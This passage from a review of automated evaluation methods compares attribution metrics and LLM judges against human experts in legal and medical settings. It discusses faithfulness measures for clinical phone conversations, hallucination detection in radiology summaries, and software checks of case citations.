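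Enguehard and colleagues also propose letting the judge clear answers that it gives a perfect correctness score and a high relevance score, so that lawyers review only the rest. They estimate that this would save up to half of the review time on company contracts. A firm would first need to count how many wrong answers the judge clears, which could be many, since its correctness scores had a correlation of 0.26 with expert ratings.

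### The best metric changes with the data

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* shows why it is risky to pick one metric that works well on a public test and use it everywhere. The paper compared eight automated scorers with human labels of whether a source supports a sentence or claim. It rated each scorer by the chance that it gives a supported sentence a higher score than an unsupported one. A perfect scorer would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. The table shows four of the eight.

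| Set of answers | Word overlap | BERTScore | General entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA, long answers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch, search engines | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA, specialist questions | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID, long answers with short sources | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

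The general entailment model was the best scorer on short claims but did little better than chance on the long answers in LFQA. It was the best scorer again on HAGRID, so long answers alone don't explain the poor result. The difficulty may be long sources, since those in LFQA run to about 320 words, while those in HAGRID are short quotations. Letting the model read twice as much text at once did not help.

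Choosing the scorer with the best average on other data doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers chose a scorer this way for each of the first four sets, using the other three, it scored an average of 0.17 below the best available. MiniCheck was the safest fixed choice because it never did very badly compared with the others, but it never led by more than a trivial margin on any of these sets.

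A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was more consistent, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four sets without dropping sharply on LFQA. However, it cost about 100 times as much as the cheap scorers and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

The ExpertQA results are the most worrying for law and medicine, because professionals ask specialist questions. All eight scorers did poorly on ExpertQA. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 40 items from each of the first four sets. They matched the human labels for 93% and 88% of the AttributedQA items respectively, but for only 58% and 63% of the ExpertQA items. Across all 160 items, the two models had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people, so using one model to check the other would have given false reassurance.

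Changing the judge can also change which system ranks first. Pérez and colleagues had seven models answer ten questions from Colombian guidelines on maternal care. Claude 3.5 had the highest faithfulness score (0.78) when GPT-4o was the judge, but Mistral had the highest (0.84) when Claude 3.5 was the judge. A physician who marked the answers for correctness put GPT-3.5 first, with nine out of ten. The physician's ranking needn't match either judge's, because correctness and faithfulness are different qualities, but both judges were scoring faithfulness. Ten questions are too few to show which model was best, but the judges' disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one judge for a close ranking.

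### Metrics in clinical conversations

General metrics can also penalise what a good clinician would do. *ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) concerns a system that phones patients after cataract surgery and answers their questions. Suppose a patient mentions an itchy eye and the system replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Mild itching is common after the operation. Is it getting worse?" A metric that treats all three sentences as claims could score the reply 0.33 because only the second is supported, even though the other two make no medical claim.

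RAGAS builds claims from the question and the answer together, so in a conversation it can attribute a patient's mistake to the system. Rewriting the answer as short claims can also remove a clinically important qualification.

He and colleagues therefore propose "conversational faithfulness", which counts only sentences that contain information and measures the share of them that the passages support. The reply about itching would score 1 out of 1. They tested the measure on 148 replies to real patients' questions, half of which annotators had judged faithful overall. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new measure scored 0.98 and the older definition 0.83.

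People calculated both scores by hand in this test, so it shows that the new definition is closer to what people mean by "faithful", but not that software can apply it. The test also included only replies with conversational elements, which favours a measure designed for such replies. When eight language models computed the new score, the best matched the human labels only 72% of the time, and the small Llama 3 8B only 39%. Current models may do better than these older ones.

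A reply with no information also gets a perfect score on conversational faithfulness, so a system could score well by being sympathetic and telling patients nothing. To prevent this, the team also measured whether the retrieved passages are relevant and whether the system refuses when it has no suitable information. A question about stomach cramps is outside the scope of a call about eye surgery but urgent after a bowel operation, so the right response depends on the operation. Models did much better on these yes/no checks, with a best accuracy of 87% for relevance and 95% for refusals.

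The three measures, together with whether the question was within the system's scope, predicted surgeons' ratings of harm fairly well. However, the test used fewer than 30 answers, and clinicians had deliberately written some of the harmful ones. The result is promising, but the test was too small to support using the measures in place of surgeons' ratings.

Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, deal with a different problem, which is that a right answer may have nothing to do with the retrieved documents. They sort results by whether the retriever found the answer and whether a model judge thinks the response stuck to the passages:

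| | Judge: response follows the passages | Judge: response does not |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever found the answer | Effective use | Information blindness |
| Retriever did not find it | Lucky guess, or hallucination | Correct rejection |

One paper reports that, in tests on medical questions, 33.9% of responses were lucky guesses and accuracy was 14% higher than the share of responses grounded in evidence.

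The lucky-guess figure may include responses that a passage did support. A response counted as a lucky guess when the judge rated it as grounded but the matching software found no answer in the passages. The software looked for the same words or a similar meaning, with fixed cut-offs, so it could have missed a paraphrase. Clinicians would have to read a sample of these cases to establish whether the judge or the software was right.

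### Finding invented details in medical records

Model judges may do well on one quality and badly on another. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) in Moscow had six models summarise the records of 30 patients for radiologists. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on ratings for the 180 summaries. Six medium-sized open models then rated the same summaries.

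The researchers measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 when raters rank everything in the same order. The best judge scored 0.76 for relevance and 0.73 for completeness. For hallucinations, the six judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

Those numbers look better than they are, because if each W compares one judge with the radiologists' agreed rating, unrelated ratings would give about 0.5, not 0. In that case, the best judge's relevance ratings correlated moderately with the radiologists' ratings, and the judges' hallucination ratings hardly correlated with them. Yes/no labels also produce many ties, which lower W unless the researchers correct for them, so the judges may have done somewhat better on hallucinations than the figures suggest.

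The examples support the researchers' conclusion that these judges should not be used to look for hallucinations. One summary described a smoker as also abusing alcohol, which his record didn't mention, and the judge did not flag it. In another case, the judge wrongly flagged a chest X-ray in the summary, dated 4 April 2025, as missing from the record.

The scale also affected the scores. One judge rated the completeness of the same summary as 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time. Most judges agreed best with the radiologists when the instructions described only the two ends of the scale, and none did best overall when the instructions described every point. A scoring guide that suits human raters may therefore need testing again before a model uses it.

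### When the experts disagree with one another

In their study of human-rights cases, Raina and colleagues had three model judges and three senior law students rate the same legal reasoning. The model judges' scores for how comprehensive each step was correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The model judges agreed with one another much more (alpha 0.41) than the students did (0.09). The researchers conclude that the model judges are consistent but cannot replace people.

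The low correlations are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because the students' scores were inconsistent. If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured comprehensiveness perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with that average. By this rough calculation, the best judge's 0.33 is about two thirds of what was possible. The judges might share a bias, as the researchers suspect, or their scores might reflect real differences that the students scored erratically. Determining which is true would require more reliable human ratings.

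The model judges were good enough for choosing between prompts, since all three ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did. But their absolute scores differed. For conciseness, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the highest scores and Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, tested three older open models as judges against a legal expert. The expert decided whether extracts from the facts of human-rights cases supported a finding that the state had violated a right, and whether they were sufficient for that finding. Kappa between model and expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The study had only 30 sets of extracts from ten cases, and the interval around the best result, 0.05 to 0.71, is too wide to tell whether that model's agreement with the expert was very weak or substantial.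 Only one expert rated the extracts, so there is no agreement between experts to compare these results with.

### What software checks well and badly

Software is most dependable when it only has to look up a recorded answer. The clearest example is checking whether a cited case exists, which a program can do with a database and no judgment from a language model. The program should compare the name, court and year, because an invented case may carry the reference number of a real one. If the database is incomplete, the program will also flag some genuine but obscure decisions as invented, so a person has to check the cases it can't find.

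A program can also search a document for a quoted sentence or a numbered paragraph, such as the one that Westlaw's tool made up for a bankruptcy rule. Matching names is nearly as easy, as Caruzzo and colleagues showed with their check for evidence about the wrong drug.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and how well automated scorers do it depends on the material. SourceCheckup usually agreed with doctors about medical references, but all eight scorers in the audit did poorly on specialist questions.

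Checking whether a case still governs is even harder, because the answer usually lies outside the cited document. An entailment model would classify *Casey* as support for the undue-burden test because the text of the opinion does support it, even though *Casey* has since been overruled.

Connecting the program to a citator would catch that error, but not the answer that cited *People v. Lopez* for the rule that *Lopez* had rejected, because a citator could report no problem with *Lopez* itself.

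A citator can also be too strict, because it may attach a warning to a whole case that has lost its authority on only one point. The warning doesn't show whether the point a lawyer wants to cite still stands. A firm can check at little cost that every citation exists, but it needs a lawyer to read the later decision and compare it with the claim.
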